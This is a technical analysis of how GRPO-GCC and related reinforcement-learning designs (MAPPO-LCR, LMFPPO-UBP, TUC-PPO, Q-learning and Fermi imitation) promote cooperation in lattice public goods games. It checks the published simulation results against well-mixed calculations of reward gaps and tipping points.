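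If all eight candidates are the same, so are their rewards. Their standard deviation is then zero, which leaves the score undefined. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that standard implementations set the score to zero in this case, so the agent learns nothing from its reward. In language-model tests, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that the KL penalty dominated the remaining change to the model. On the lattice, even the KL penalty is weak, because the reference policy is never more than one iteration old.

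An agent that cooperates with probability x draws eight identical candidates with probability x⁸ + (1 − x)⁸. That probability is 0.8% when x is 50%, 43% when x is 10%, and 92% when x is 1%. Bay and Yearick checked the formula in a training run on 6,000 simulated problems, and it matched the share of wasted groups almost exactly.

A population that has learned to defect therefore explores little. If its agents cooperate 1% of the time and a new incentive makes cooperation more rewarding than defection, only about 3,100 of 40,000 agents have a mixed set of candidates to learn from in any iteration. Recovery is still possible, because a lone cooperative candidate gets a score of 2.65 and all the agents share what those 3,100 learn. But if the agents cooperate only once in a million choices, the whole population produces a cooperative candidate only about once every three iterations.

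Filling the lattice with defectors does not create such a population, because the lattice holds only the agents' last actions. Their next actions depend on the policy, and an untrained network usually gives both actions a probability near one half, whatever the lattice contains.

### Holding the other agents fixed

The sign result assumes that no other agent moves while the algorithm scores an agent's candidates. Yang and colleagues' published algorithm does score them at the current state of the lattice, but the environment is still non-stationary across iterations because all the agents learn at once.

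The result would not hold if an implementation drew a new action for every agent each time it scored a candidate. In a random, equal mix of cooperators and defectors at r = 4 and ρ = 1, the neighbours' choices would make a defector's reward vary by about 2.4 and a cooperator's by about 3, compared with a gap of 0.75. The average score of cooperating would drop from 1 to about 0.15. A bigger bonus would then help, because it would be easier to distinguish from the noise.

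Whether an algorithm encourages cooperation also depends on whose rewards it compares. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where each sample's reward depends on the others in its group. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each sample's reward, so in these cases it penalises a sample for raising the others' rewards. If a designer applied GRPO to the five players of a single public goods game and compared each player with the other four, a contributor at r = 4 would lose 0.2 and give the others 0.8 each. Its reward would fall by 1 relative to theirs, so the algorithm would discourage cooperation more strongly than the game itself does.

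GRPO-GCC avoids this by comparing an agent only with itself. But at r = 4, a cooperator on the lattice also creates 16 units for other agents, and these don't enter its score. Sharing one network doesn't make the agents optimise their total reward either. Gao and colleagues show that when copies of one policy each learn from their own reward, training settles at a symmetric equilibrium, where no copy gains by deviating alone. The policy at that equilibrium can be far from the best one for the population.

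### Which parts are decentralised

GRPO-GCC agents act on local observations, but their learning is centralised because all 40,000 update one shared network. Two agents with identical surroundings always have the same probability of cooperating, so they can't settle into different roles. GRPO-GCC doesn't use the population-wide value estimate that Yang and colleagues use in MAPPO-LCR, but its reward still requires a count of all cooperators in every iteration.

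Scoring the candidates also requires the payoff of the action that the agent didn't take. A simulator can compute that payoff easily, but an agent that acts once per round in the real world would have to know the payoff rule and the choices of the twelve others who share its groups.

The cooperation rate enters the reward but not the network's input, so agents don't observe g and can't respond to it directly. When g changes, their behaviour adapts only as further training changes the network. If training stops, the bonus no longer influences them.

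### Q-learning and the Fermi rule

Yang and colleagues compare GRPO with two older ways of updating behaviour. Under the Fermi rule, the standard model of imitation on lattices, an agent with payoff Πᵢ picks a neighbour with payoff Πⱼ and copies its action with probability

1 / (1 + exp[(Πᵢ − Πⱼ)/κ]).

The number κ sets the amount of noise. At κ = 0.1, an agent has a 73% chance of copying a neighbour who earns 0.1 more and a 27% chance of copying one who earns 0.1 less.

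A tabular Q-learner keeps its estimates in a table, with an entry Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s. In symbols, after a reward π and a move to situation s′, the new value of Q(s, a) is

(1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[π + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available next. The learning rate α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and the discount factor γ sets how much the future counts.

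| Learner | What it compares | Effect of a larger payoff difference | Future rewards | How an abandoned action returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the lattice | The agent's own two actions | None, unless the sign changes | Not counted | Only if the policy still samples it |
| Tabular Q-learning | Estimates for the agent's own two actions | Moves the estimates further | Counted with weight γ | Through random exploration |
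| Fermi rule | The agent's payoff and a neighbour's | Makes copying the higher earner more likely | Not counted | Only if a neighbour still uses it |

Agents that count future rewards can sustain cooperation without any bonus. In *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave each agent on a 100 × 100 lattice a table of six estimates, one for each of two actions in three situations: more cooperators than defectors among its four neighbours, equal numbers, or fewer. The agents chose at random 1% of the time and otherwise took the action with the higher estimate. Cooperation appeared above r ≈ 3.29, compared with r ≈ 4.59 for imitators under the Fermi rule. The Q-learners earned payoffs only from the group centred on themselves. If the imitators did too, that may explain why their threshold is so far above the 3.74 that Perc and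 colleagues report.

The cooperating Q-learners were scattered over the grid, whereas the cooperating imitators survived in clusters. Zheng and colleagues attribute the scattering to how Q-learners behave when most neighbours defect. At r = 3.32, an agent with one cooperating neighbour earns 0.66 by defecting and 0.33 by cooperating, but defecting tends to return the neighbourhood to complete defection, where nobody earns anything. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the agent's value estimates for the two actions stay close and the higher one changes from time to time, so the agents mostly defect but sometimes cooperate. GRPO agents score only the current round, so they have no such reason to cooperate below r = 5.

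In the experiments above, each agent's payoff depends on its neighbours. *Algorithmic Learning in Local and Global Public Goods Games* (Herings, Michaelides and Seel, 2026) compares a repeated game of this kind with a global version, where each agent's reward depends on everyone's contributions. Without any added signal, Q-learners typically learned conditional cooperation, supported by moderate punishment of defectors. They coordinated on it more easily and cooperated more in the global game.

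Imitators do the opposite. In Eshel, Samuelson and Shaked's *Altruists, Egoists, and Hooligans in a Local Interaction Model*, altruists survive if they live close together, because they benefit mostly one another and their high payoffs lead others to copy them. They lose that advantage in a global game.

The Q-learners may cooperate without reaching a game-theoretic equilibrium. Herings and colleagues found that almost no simulations reached a symmetric subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which no agent could gain by deviating at any point in the game. A moderate share of the global runs met the weaker condition of Nash equilibrium. In many local runs, an agent could have gained by changing a single move.

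Adding a bonus based on g to a local game probably wouldn't reproduce the advantage of the global game. Conditional cooperation requires agents to detect a defection and respond to it, and on a lattice of 40,000 agents, one defector changes g by only 0.0025 percentage points.

### Added rewards that leave the game unchanged

Designers often add rewards to speed up learning without meaning to change what the agents should finally do. Potential-based shaping does this by assigning a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s. When the state changes from s to s′, the agent receives an extra

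F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose the potential is proportional to the cooperation rate, so agents receive a reward when cooperation rises and a penalty when it falls. An agent that cooperates for one extra round raises the next state's potential by a small amount d and gains γd. One round later it loses d, which is γd when discounted back to the round in which it cooperated. If the others' behaviour doesn't change, the gain and loss cancel, and the agent has no new reason to cooperate.

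Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential-based shaping rewards leave a single agent's best policy unchanged. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) extends the theorem to any number of players, who can each have a different potential. The added reward lowers the long-run value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the ranking of actions stays the same. The shaped game therefore has the same Nash equilibria as the original. According to *MARS-RA* (2026), this holds even if the potential changes during training.

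Lu and colleagues also prove a converse, that for any added reward that depends on the states but lacks this form, some game exists in which it changes the equilibrium. Their example has a direct route and a detour to the same final state. The direct route has a slightly higher total reward until the added reward makes the detour better. Such a reward may still leave other games' equilibria unchanged, and the GCC bonus also depends on the agent's action, so it has to be checked separately.

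A large enough GCC bonus changes the original one-round game. It reverses the sign of the reward gap at intermediate cooperation rates and creates a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors that the original game doesn't have. Cooperators keep the bonus, which isn't deducted from their later rewards.

A potential-based signal couldn't produce cooperation in the one-round game when r is below 5, because universal defection is the only equilibrium there and shaping would preserve it. The signal might still help far-sighted Q-learners, since repeated play can have cooperative equilibria that they struggle to find. For a learner that counts only the current round, γ is zero, so the added reward is −Φ(s) whichever action the learner takes. GRPO would remove this term when it subtracts the mean reward.

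## What the simulations of the bonus found

Yang and colleagues tested GRPO-GCC on a 200 × 200 lattice with an incentive strength of 1, training each population of 40,000 agents for 1,000 iterations. They varied the enhancement factor from 3 to 6 in steps of 0.1 and repeated the training 50 times at each value, with and without the bonus. They also published curves and maps of individual populations that began in one of three patterns: defectors in the upper half of the grid and cooperators in the lower half, each agent's strategy chosen by a coin toss, or defectors everywhere.

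### Cooperation with and without the bonus

In runs that started from the half-and-half pattern, cooperation was negligible up to r = 3.5 but settled at about 85% at r = 3.6. It passed 90% within 100 iterations at r = 4.0, reached about 98% at r = 4.6, and reached 100% from r = 5.0. Without the bonus, agents trained with GRPO ended up defecting whenever r was below 5. About 60% cooperated at exactly 5, where the two actions have equal payoffs, and above 5 all of them did.

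For comparison, Yang and colleagues ran tabular Q-learners and imitators that follow the Fermi rule:

| Learner | Where cooperation begins | Cooperation at r = 4.0 | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO-GCC | r = 3.6 | Over 90% | 100%, from r = 5.0 |
| GRPO without the bonus | r = 5.0 | Almost none | 100%, above r = 5.0 |
| Q-learning | About 30% already at r = 3.0 | About 41% | Under 60%, even at r = 6.0 |
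| Fermi rule | Just above r = 3.6 | Just under 60% | 100%, above r = 5.0 |

*PPO-ACT*, an earlier paper from the same group (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), reported nearly the same figures for the two older learners, with about 42% cooperation for Q-learning and 57% for the Fermi rule at r = 4.0. The value of r at which cooperation begins among the imitators is also close to the 3.74 that Perc and colleagues give.

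PPO-ACT has no bonus for cooperators, so this agreement suggests that the Q-learners and imitators in the GRPO-GCC comparison didn't receive one either. If so, comparing them with GRPO-GCC can't show whether GRPO is a better learner for this game, because GRPO-GCC differs from them in both algorithm and rewards. Only the comparison between GRPO runs with and without the bonus isolates the effect of the bonus.

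Q-learning is also a weak baseline here. At r = 6, an agent earns 1 more by cooperating than by defecting, whatever its neighbours do, yet more than 40% of the Q-learners defected. This may be because of noise: in an evenly mixed population at r = 6, the neighbours' choices make an agent's reward vary by about 3.6 from round to round, which could hide the gain of 1 from cooperating.

Yang and colleagues also tried six incentive strengths between 0.1 and 10, and found that with larger values, agents cooperated at lower enhancement factors. At ρ = 1, more than 80% of agents cooperated once r passed 3.5. At ρ = 10, more than 95% did at nearly every r from 3 to 6, and the well-mixed formula gives about 98% or more over that range. But at ρ = 10 the bonus can multiply a cooperator's payoff by as much as 3.5, which makes the game very different. Yang and colleagues used ρ = 1 in the other experiments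 to avoid biasing the agents too heavily toward cooperation.

### Agreement with the calculated stable states

The well-mixed calculation predicts the results from the half-and-half pattern closely:

| r | Calculated outcome from an even split | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0% | Negligible |
| 3.6 | 85% | About 85% |
| 4.0 | 92% | Over 90% |
| 4.6 | 98% | About 98% |
| 5.0 | 100% | 100% |

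The calculation uses only the payoffs, r, ρ and the even split at the start, with no details of the neural networks. The final level of cooperation therefore seems to follow from the game and the bonus. Other algorithms that respond to the sign of the reward gap should settle at similar levels.

The onset, by contrast, depends on how many agents cooperate at the start. By the same formula, a population that began with 30% cooperators would need r to be above about 4.1, while one that began with 70% would need only about 3.4. Cooperation took hold at r = 3.6, where the tipping point is 49%, and failed at r = 3.5, where it is 54%, so in a well-mixed population the starting rate must have been between those two figures. An untrained network would produce such a rate if it gave both actions a probability near one half. The onset of 3.6 is thus partly a consequence of how the policies were initialised.

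The populations' settling times also fit the earlier analysis of GRPO. At an even split, the reward gap is 36 times as large at r = 4.6 as at r = 3.6, so under the replicator equation cooperation would at first rise 36 times as fast. In the simulations, the population settled after about 40 iterations at r = 3.6 and about 60 at r = 4.6. Settling times this close are roughly what we would expect if the agents' normalised scores depend only on the sign of the gap.

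### Defector clusters at r = 3.6

At r = 4.6, cooperation reached about 98% within 50 or 60 iterations for all three starting patterns, and the remaining defectors were scattered over the grid.

The outcomes at r = 3.6 were less uniform. When the agents started in the half-and-half pattern, cooperation rose steadily to 85%, with cooperators and defectors mixed together. When they started in the coin-toss pattern, cooperation rose and then oscillated around an intermediate level. Cooperators stayed in the majority, but the defectors gradually gathered into compact clusters. When every agent started as a defector, cooperators again became dominant, and the defectors formed fewer, larger clusters.

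Yang and colleagues attribute the oscillations to the bonus itself, which weakens when cooperation gets too high and so lets defectors return. The calculation supports this. GRPO agents also tend to overshoot the stable state, which would add to the oscillations.

The clusters, which the well-mixed calculation can't explain, may arise because a percentage bonus is worth more among cooperative neighbours. Suppose 85% of the population cooperates at r = 3.6. An agent surrounded entirely by cooperators gains 0.26 by cooperating rather than defecting, while an agent deep inside a block of defectors loses 1.58. Cooperating raises an agent's reward only if cooperators fill at least 18 of the 20 other places in its five groups.

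Agents therefore do best by matching their surroundings, which would allow a cluster of defectors to persist. The clusters can spread only so far, because if they grew enough to lower the global cooperation rate, the percentage bonus would rise and agents at their edges would start to do better by cooperating.

This doesn't explain why the half-and-half population formed no clusters at the same r. The networks may have differed in how strongly they responded to an agent's neighbours. Chance could also explain the difference, since only one population was published for each pattern.

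### The test that began with defectors everywhere

In the all-defectors test, Yang and colleagues had every agent start by defecting. Cooperation still became dominant after several dozen iterations at r = 3.6, and reached about 98% within 50 iterations at r = 4.6. They take this as evidence of "robust cooperative emergence even under all-defectors initialization".

This appears to contradict the calculation, in which universal defection is stable at both values of r. At r = 3.6, cooperation should die out unless it first reaches 49%. Probably only the initial actions on the grid were defections, while the untrained policy network still cooperated about half the time. If so, the three starting patterns would become nearly identical after one step.

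Yang and colleagues don't give this explanation for GRPO-GCC, but the group's other papers support it. For MAPPO-LCR, a later method with a local bonus, Yang and colleagues explain that the agents start as defectors but the network starts random, so the first round of play already contains some cooperation. In *TUC-PPO* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), where the reward includes team welfare, cooperation in an all-defectors test at r = 3.0 rose to around 50% and then declined to zero. In *LMFPPO-UBP* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which penalises defectors, cooperation in the same test at r = 4.0 rose to about 55% and disappeared within 100 iterations.

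Cooperation collapsed in both of those tests, so rewards are unlikely to have caused the initial rise. Random networks are a better explanation, but the rise doesn't appear every time. Yang and colleagues saw no cooperation at any point in the MAPPO-LCR test at r = 4.1.

PPO-ACT provides more direct evidence that the network matters more than the initial actions. Yang and colleagues trained its agents for 1,000 iterations at r = 5.0, then reset the agents' actions, kept the trained network, and lowered r. After a reset to the half-and-half pattern at r = 4.0, 96% of the agents cooperated after one iteration and all did after two. In another test, they reset every agent to defection and lowered r only to 4.8. Half the agents cooperated in the next iteration, and all did within ten.

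The GRPO-GCC tests therefore don't show that the bonus can get a population to cooperate once it has learned to defect, and the reward gap implies that it can't.

### The 50 repeated runs

The bonus looks much less effective in the repeated runs than in the individual curves. At r = 3.6, the 95% confidence interval for the cooperation rate is 5% to 22%, although Yang and colleagues write that cooperation is consistently above 80% from that value onward. The interval is 41% to 67% at r = 4.0 and doesn't lie entirely above 80% until r = 4.3.

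One hypothesis is that the population stayed above the tipping point in some runs and settled at the upper stable state, while in others it fell below and ended in universal defection. An average of 13.5% would then describe none of the runs, and the claim of more than 80% would be true of the successful ones.

The width of the intervals offers a way to test this. If every run ends either at zero or at the calculated stable state, the average determines what share of the runs succeeded. That share in turn determines how wide the confidence interval should be. The table below uses the midpoint of each published interval as the average:

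| r | Share of runs that would have succeeded | Interval expected from a split | Published interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 16% | 5–22% | 5–22% |
| 3.7 | 27% | 12–35% | 12–35% |
| 3.8 | 34% | 18–42% | 18–42% |
| 3.9 | 44% | 27–53% | 27–53% |
| 4.0 | 59% | 41–67% | 41–67% |
| 4.1 | 75% | 58–82% | 58–82% |
| 4.2 | 88% | 74–92% | 72–94% |
| 4.3 | 96% | 86–97% | 85–98% |

The expected and published intervals agree to the nearest percentage point up to r = 4.1. This agreement suggests that the runs split between two extremes, because such a split produces the widest possible interval for a given average. At r = 4.0, the published interval is 26 points wide. It would have been less than six points wide if all 50 runs had ended within ten points of 54%.

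The group has also tested two related algorithms, PPO-ACT and TUC-PPO. In their papers on these algorithms, Yang and colleagues report that each run ended at either 0% or 100% cooperation. They attribute the split to learning amplifying small random differences in the agents' initial behaviour.

Each agent's own coin toss can't explain those differences, because the average of 40,000 tosses is far too close to one half to reach the tipping point of 34% at r = 4.0. The random network is a more plausible source. All the agents share it, so if its initial weights favour defection, they bias the whole population, and adding more agents doesn't average the bias out.

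Even this doesn't fully explain the results. If initial networks were as likely to favour cooperation as defection, at least half of the runs should have succeeded at r = 3.6, where the tipping point is just below 50%. Judging from the intervals, only about one in six did. Perhaps untrained networks usually favour defection in this setting, or perhaps cooperation drops early in training, before the bonus has much effect.

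A split between successful and failed runs also doesn't explain the individual curves. If one run in six succeeds at r = 3.6, the chance that three independent runs all succeed is less than 1 in 200, but cooperators came to dominate from all three starting patterns. The three populations may have begun with the same random weights, or Yang and colleagues may have chosen successful runs to illustrate the method.

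Two of their other statements conflict with the intervals. They write that average cooperation exceeds 85% with little variation beyond r = 4.0, but the interval at r = 4.1 is 58% to 82%. They also describe the distributions of outcomes as concentrated and symmetric, but runs that split between universal defection and high cooperation would form two separate groups.

### GRPO without the bonus below r = 5

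The results for GRPO alone contain another discrepancy. Yang and colleagues write that it produces no cooperation below r = 5, but their intervals for its cooperation rate are 0% to 12% at r = 4.3, 0% to 49% at r = 4.6, and 35% to 81% at r = 4.9. A tipping point can't explain this, because there is none without the bonus.

These intervals are also too wide to be what their label suggests. For 50 runs that each end between 0% and 100%, an ordinary 95% confidence interval for the average can span at most about 29 percentage points. The published intervals are wider than that at every r from 4.5 to 5.1, and the one at r = 4.7 spans 63 points. Either Yang and colleagues used a different method, or the figures contain errors. The intervals that are too wide include the one at r = 5.1, from 61% to 92%, which seemed to count against the rule that GRPO follows only the sign of the gap.

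The group's earlier and later results favour the statement that cooperation is absent. In both the TUC-PPO and LMFPPO-UBP studies, Yang and colleagues ran standard PPO in 50-run tests and found that cooperation was zero, or within rounding of zero, for every r they list below 5. PPO estimates rewards differently from GRPO, but its agents face the same payoffs.

Leftover randomness in a policy can look like cooperation. In the LMFPPO-UBP study, Yang and colleagues tested a version without the penalty on defectors and varied the entropy weight, a setting that rewards random behaviour. When they raised the weight to 0.05, cooperation appeared at r = 4.6. GRPO agents that hadn't finished learning after 1,000 iterations might also appear to cooperate for this reason.

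The main effect of the bonus holds despite these problems. At r = 4.0, the interval is 41% to 67% with the bonus and zero without it. How reliably a population reaches the high cooperation shown in the curves remains uncertain.

### Missing comparisons

Yang and colleagues didn't compare GCC with a bonus that ignores the cooperation rate. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the population-level signal matters or whether any sufficiently large bonus for cooperators would be enough.

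In theory, a flat payment would do better than GCC at r = 4. Once the population has settled under GCC, the average bonus must equal what an agent loses by cooperating, 5 − r, or agents would still gain by switching. At r = 4, cooperators therefore receive about 1 unit each. A flat payment of slightly more than 1 would make cooperation the better choice for every agent at every cooperation rate. The population would then reach universal cooperation even from universal defection, as long as agents occasionally tried cooperating, and nobody would have to count the cooperators.

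GCC has an advantage if the designer doesn't know r. With ρ fixed at 1, it can sustain cooperation for any r from 3.6 to 5, because the population moves to a level where the bonus matches the cost. A flat payment of 1.5 would cover the same range but would be larger than necessary when r is high.

A constant percentage bonus would test the effect of the bonus's shape more directly. If cooperators always received 25% extra, the largest bonus GCC gives at ρ = 1, the tipping point at r = 4 would be 31% instead of 34%, and cooperation would rise to 100% above it. The main effect of the peak at one half would then be that 8% of the population continues to defect.

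To test whether GCC can restore cooperation after it has collapsed, researchers could train a population without the bonus at r = 4 until nearly everyone defects, then keep the trained network and switch the bonus on. The two-stage training in PPO-ACT already provides most of the procedure. They could also start other populations with networks that cooperate 20%, 40% or 60% of the time to locate the tipping point and check whether it moves with r and ρ as calculated.

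The opposite test would remove the bonus after cooperation has settled and let training continue. At r = 4, the gap would return to −1 and agents should learn to defect. Continued cooperation alone wouldn't show that the agents had a lasting reason to cooperate. In the half-and-half tests of PPO-ACT, Yang and colleagues found that lowering r from 5.0 to 3.0 led to universal defection within 27 iterations. When they lowered it to 4.0, cooperation stayed at 100%, although any agent could have earned 1 more by defecting. The network may have given cooperation such a high probability that its agents no longer tried defecting. An experiment that removes the bonus would therefore have to check that the agents still sample both actions.

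No other group seems to have published a replication of GRPO-GCC. In later studies of MAPPO-LCR and LMFPPO-UBP, Yang and colleagues use the same kind of lattice, but they compare those methods with versions of PPO, Q-learning and the Fermi rule, and don't test GRPO-GCC again.

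## Is the global part doing the work? Local signals and welfare constraints compared

No published study seems to have run GRPO-GCC with a local count of cooperators instead of the global one. The nearest evidence comes from three other designs the same group tested on the same 200 × 200 lattice. MAPPO-LCR (December 2025) rewards agents for cooperation in their own neighbourhood. LMFPPO-UBP (February 2026) fines defectors who have cooperating neighbours. TUC-PPO (July 2025) mixes each agent's payoff with a "team" term and sets a minimum for that term's average over all agents.

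The reward gap makes them comparable: each signal has to add more than 5 − r to the gain from cooperating before cooperation pays.

### A reward for cooperation nearby

In MAPPO-LCR, Yang and colleagues add ζN/4 to each agent's payoff. N is the number of cooperators among the agent and its four neighbours, and ζ is a weight. Defectors receive this reward too, so it looks like a reward for living in a good neighbourhood. But the agent is one of the five they count. If it cooperates, N rises by one and it earns an extra ζ/4, whatever its neighbours do:

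Δ = r − 5 + ζ/4.

At ζ = 3, the weight in the main experiments, cooperating earns an extra 0.75, so agents should cooperate whenever r is above 4.25. Yang and colleagues ran the training 50 times at each value of r. Every population defected up to r = 4.3 and cooperated from r = 4.4. Without the local reward, the threshold stayed at 5.0.

The prediction is slightly off, because at r = 4.3 cooperating should already give an agent 0.05 more reward than defecting. Noise could make a difference that small hard to detect, since the neighbours' choices make an agent's reward vary by about 3. But if noise were the only cause, at least a few of the 50 populations should have cooperated, and none did.

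Most of the local reward has no effect on incentives. When everyone cooperates, each agent receives 3.75, but 3 of that comes from its neighbours' cooperation, and it would receive that part even if it defected. A flat reward of 0.75 for each cooperator would create the same reward gap with a fifth of the total reward. Counting cooperators over the whole lattice would make the incentive far weaker. If every agent received 3.75g, its own cooperation would add less than 0.0001 to its reward. GCC avoids this problem because it rewards only cooperators.

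The reward gap is the same at every cooperation rate, so there is no tipping point. Above the threshold, even a lone cooperator gains, so universal defection is unstable. When Yang and colleagues filled the grid with defectors at r = 4.7, everyone cooperated within 90 iterations. The network was untrained at the start, as in the GRPO-GCC test, so this doesn't show that agents can unlearn defection. But the reward gap implies that they could if they still try cooperating occasionally.

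### A fine that grows with cooperating neighbours

LMFPPO-UBP leaves cooperators' payoffs alone and charges each defector p for every cooperating neighbour. Yang and colleagues motivate the fine by inequity aversion, people's dislike of unequal outcomes. An agent with n cooperating neighbours avoids a fine of pn by cooperating, and in a well-mixed population n averages 4g. The reward gap is therefore

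Δ(g) = r − 5 + 4pg.

At r = 4.3 and p = 0.5, this gap is −0.7 when nobody cooperates, +0.3 at an even split and +1.3 when everybody does. The gap rises linearly with g, so it crosses zero at most once, at the tipping point g = (5 − r)/(4p). Universal cooperation is stable if p exceeds (5 − r)/4. When r is below 5, universal defection is also stable for every p, because a defector without cooperating neighbours is not fined. The population can therefore get stuck in universal defection under the fine, as it can under GCC. However, the fine lets the population reach 100% cooperation, at which point nobody is fined.

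From an even split, cooperation should spread if r is above 5 − 2p. Yang and colleagues tried several sizes of fine:

| Fine p | Calculated r needed from an even split | r at which cooperation took hold | Calculated tipping point there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 0.35 |
| 0.7 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 0.39 |

Larger fines lower the threshold, as calculated, but cooperation consistently needs a higher r than the formula gives. The 50 repeated runs at p = 0.5 also show this. If each run ended at one extreme or the other, the published intervals imply that one population cooperated at r = 4.0, 12 at 4.1, 29 at 4.2 and 47 at 4.3. All 50 cooperated at r = 4.4 and above.

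About half the runs therefore succeeded when the calculated tipping point was near 0.41, compared with about 0.36 for GRPO-GCC. As with GRPO-GCC, populations may start below an even split or dip below it early in training. The real tipping point may also be higher than the calculated one. The all-defectors test at r = 4.0 supports this second explanation, because cooperation collapsed from about 55%, above the calculated tipping point of 50%.

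At p = 1.1 the results became erratic, with full cooperation at r = 3.0, none at 3.1, and cooperation again at higher values. Yang and colleagues conclude that excessive punishment distorts the payoffs and can trap the agents. Chance is a simpler explanation if each point shows a single run. The calculated tipping points at r = 3.0 and 3.1 are 0.45 and 0.43, and with tipping points in that range, some runs at p = 0.5 ended in cooperation and others did not.

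Their account of how cooperation spreads is also doubtful. They write that defectors at the frontier with cooperators face the heaviest punishment because cooperators surround them. On a straight frontier, however, a defector has only one cooperating neighbour and receives a quarter of the maximum fine. At r = 4.5 and p = 0.5, that fine is 0.5, exactly what the agent saves by defecting, so it has no net incentive to switch and the frontier should not move. Mixing explains the result better. In a half-and-half test at r = 4.3, cooperators and defectors mixed thoroughly, and everyone cooperated after about 20 iterations. Once the two types are evenly mixed, a typical defector has two cooperating neighbours and is fined 1.

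### A minimum for the team

TUC-PPO replaces an agent's payoff with a weighted average of its own payoff, with weight 1 − w, and a team term, with weight w. For a cooperator with n cooperating neighbours, the team term is r(n + 1)/5 − 1, which is the agent's payoff from the group centred on itself. For a defector, the team term is zero.

The name is misleading, because this term doesn't measure how well the team does. It leaves out everything a cooperator gives to others. A defector whose four neighbours all cooperate gets a team term of zero, however well the group is doing. In effect, the rule counts a cooperator's earnings from one group a second time and denies defectors the same credit. In a well-mixed population, the gain from cooperating is

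Δ(g) = (1 − w)(r − 5) + w[r(1 + 4g)/5 − 1].

When nobody cooperates, this equals (r − 5)(1 − 4w/5), which is negative for every r below 5 and every w between 0 and 1. When everybody cooperates, it equals r − 5 + 4w. Much like the fine, the team term can therefore make universal cooperation stable, but universal defection stays stable too, with a tipping point in between.

The weight w depends on the ratio of accumulated team rewards to accumulated individual rewards. If the standard logistic function converts this ratio into w, then w stays between about 0.52 and 0.55 as cooperation rises from 50% to 100%. At w = 0.52, cooperation should spread from a starting level of 50% when r is above about 3.7.

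The simulations did better than that. The confidence intervals in *TUC-PPO* correspond to 6 cooperative populations out of 50 at r = 3.3, 29 at 3.4, 43 at 3.5 and 49 at 3.6. All 50 cooperated from r = 3.7, whereas standard PPO needed r = 5. The individual curves make the results look better than this, because they show full cooperation at r = 3.3, where only about one run in eight succeeded.

The design also requires the average team term to be at least 0.5. Designers often enforce such a constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that rises for as long as the shortfall lasts. The penalty takes time to have an effect, and *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (2025) notes earlier findings that adjusting the multiplier doesn't guarantee immediate compliance.

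In TUC-PPO, the penalty may have no effect. The algorithm multiplies the shortfall by the multiplier and adds the result to the loss. But it computes the shortfall from recorded rewards, which don't change when the network's weights change, so the penalty contributes no gradient. A working version would include the multiplier in the scores used to rate actions, but the published formula for those scores contains w and not the multiplier.

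Another problem is that the update rule raises the multiplier by an amount proportional to its current value, so a multiplier that starts at zero stays at zero. This is a reading of the equations, and the code may differ.

Even a working penalty would have little effect at the values of r where TUC-PPO succeeds. At r = 3.4, an evenly split population already has an average team term of 0.52, so there is no shortfall to penalise. A stronger penalty also could not raise cooperation in a population with very few cooperators. Below a cooperation rate of (5 − r)/(4r), the same limit as for GCC, the average cooperator's team term is negative, so giving that term more weight would favour defection. In the tests at r = 3.0, where the limit is 17%, all agents ended up defecting and the average team term was zero, so the constraint failed.

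The lower threshold therefore probably comes from the team term in the reward. A run with the team term and without the penalty would settle this, but *TUC-PPO* compares the full method only with algorithms that have neither.

### Seeing the population without being paid for it

All three designs give the policy network the global cooperation rate as an input, along with the agent's own last action and a count of nearby cooperators. GRPO-GCC instead puts g in the reward and leaves it out of the input. A sceptic could therefore argue that the local designs still depend on a global signal, even though it isn't part of their rewards.

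MAPPO without its local reward is a good test of this idea because it uses population-wide information in two places. The policy network takes g as an input, and the critic is centralised. A critic is a network that estimates value, and GRPO does not have one. Training makes an action more likely if it brings more reward than the critic estimated, and less likely if it brings less. An ordinary PPO critic bases its estimate on one agent's observations, while a centralised critic uses all 40,000 actions on the lattice.

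Every MAPPO population without the local reward still defected below r = 5. Theory predicts this, because subtracting the same estimate from the rewards for both actions doesn't change which is higher. The critic did make outcomes more consistent at r = 5, where the two actions have equal rewards. The standard deviation of the cooperation rate across runs was 9.7 percentage points for MAPPO, compared with about 27 for PPO, estimated from its interval.

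Yang and colleagues got some cooperation below r = 5 from plain MAPPO by raising the entropy weight above 0.01. They compare the effect to mutation that helps a population escape defection, but the cooperation may only be leftover randomness, as in the LMFPPO tests with a high entropy weight.

Local information alone doesn't help either. Without the fine, LMFPPO agents still have a threshold of about 5, even though they see the average action of their neighbours. That average adds no new information, because it is the number of cooperating neighbours divided by four, and the network already receives that number.

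Tabular Q-learners can respond differently because they may sustain cooperation through repeated play, and information about more agents can even reduce their cooperation. In *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026) varied the number of neighbours from 1 to 12 in a prisoner's dilemma on a 50 × 50 lattice. Each agent's Q-table had one row for each possible number of cooperating neighbours. Cooperation was highest with about three neighbours. With one, agents cooperated almost solely through random exploration. With twelve, they kept changing their action and typically cooperated for just one round at a time, which Ku and colleagues attribute to information overload. But a larger neighbourhood in their model also means more opponents, so the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing more agents from the effect of playing against more of them.

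Yang, Zheng and colleagues, a separate team, found that Q-learners cooperated significantly more when they received their neighbours' payoffs as well as their neighbours' actions.

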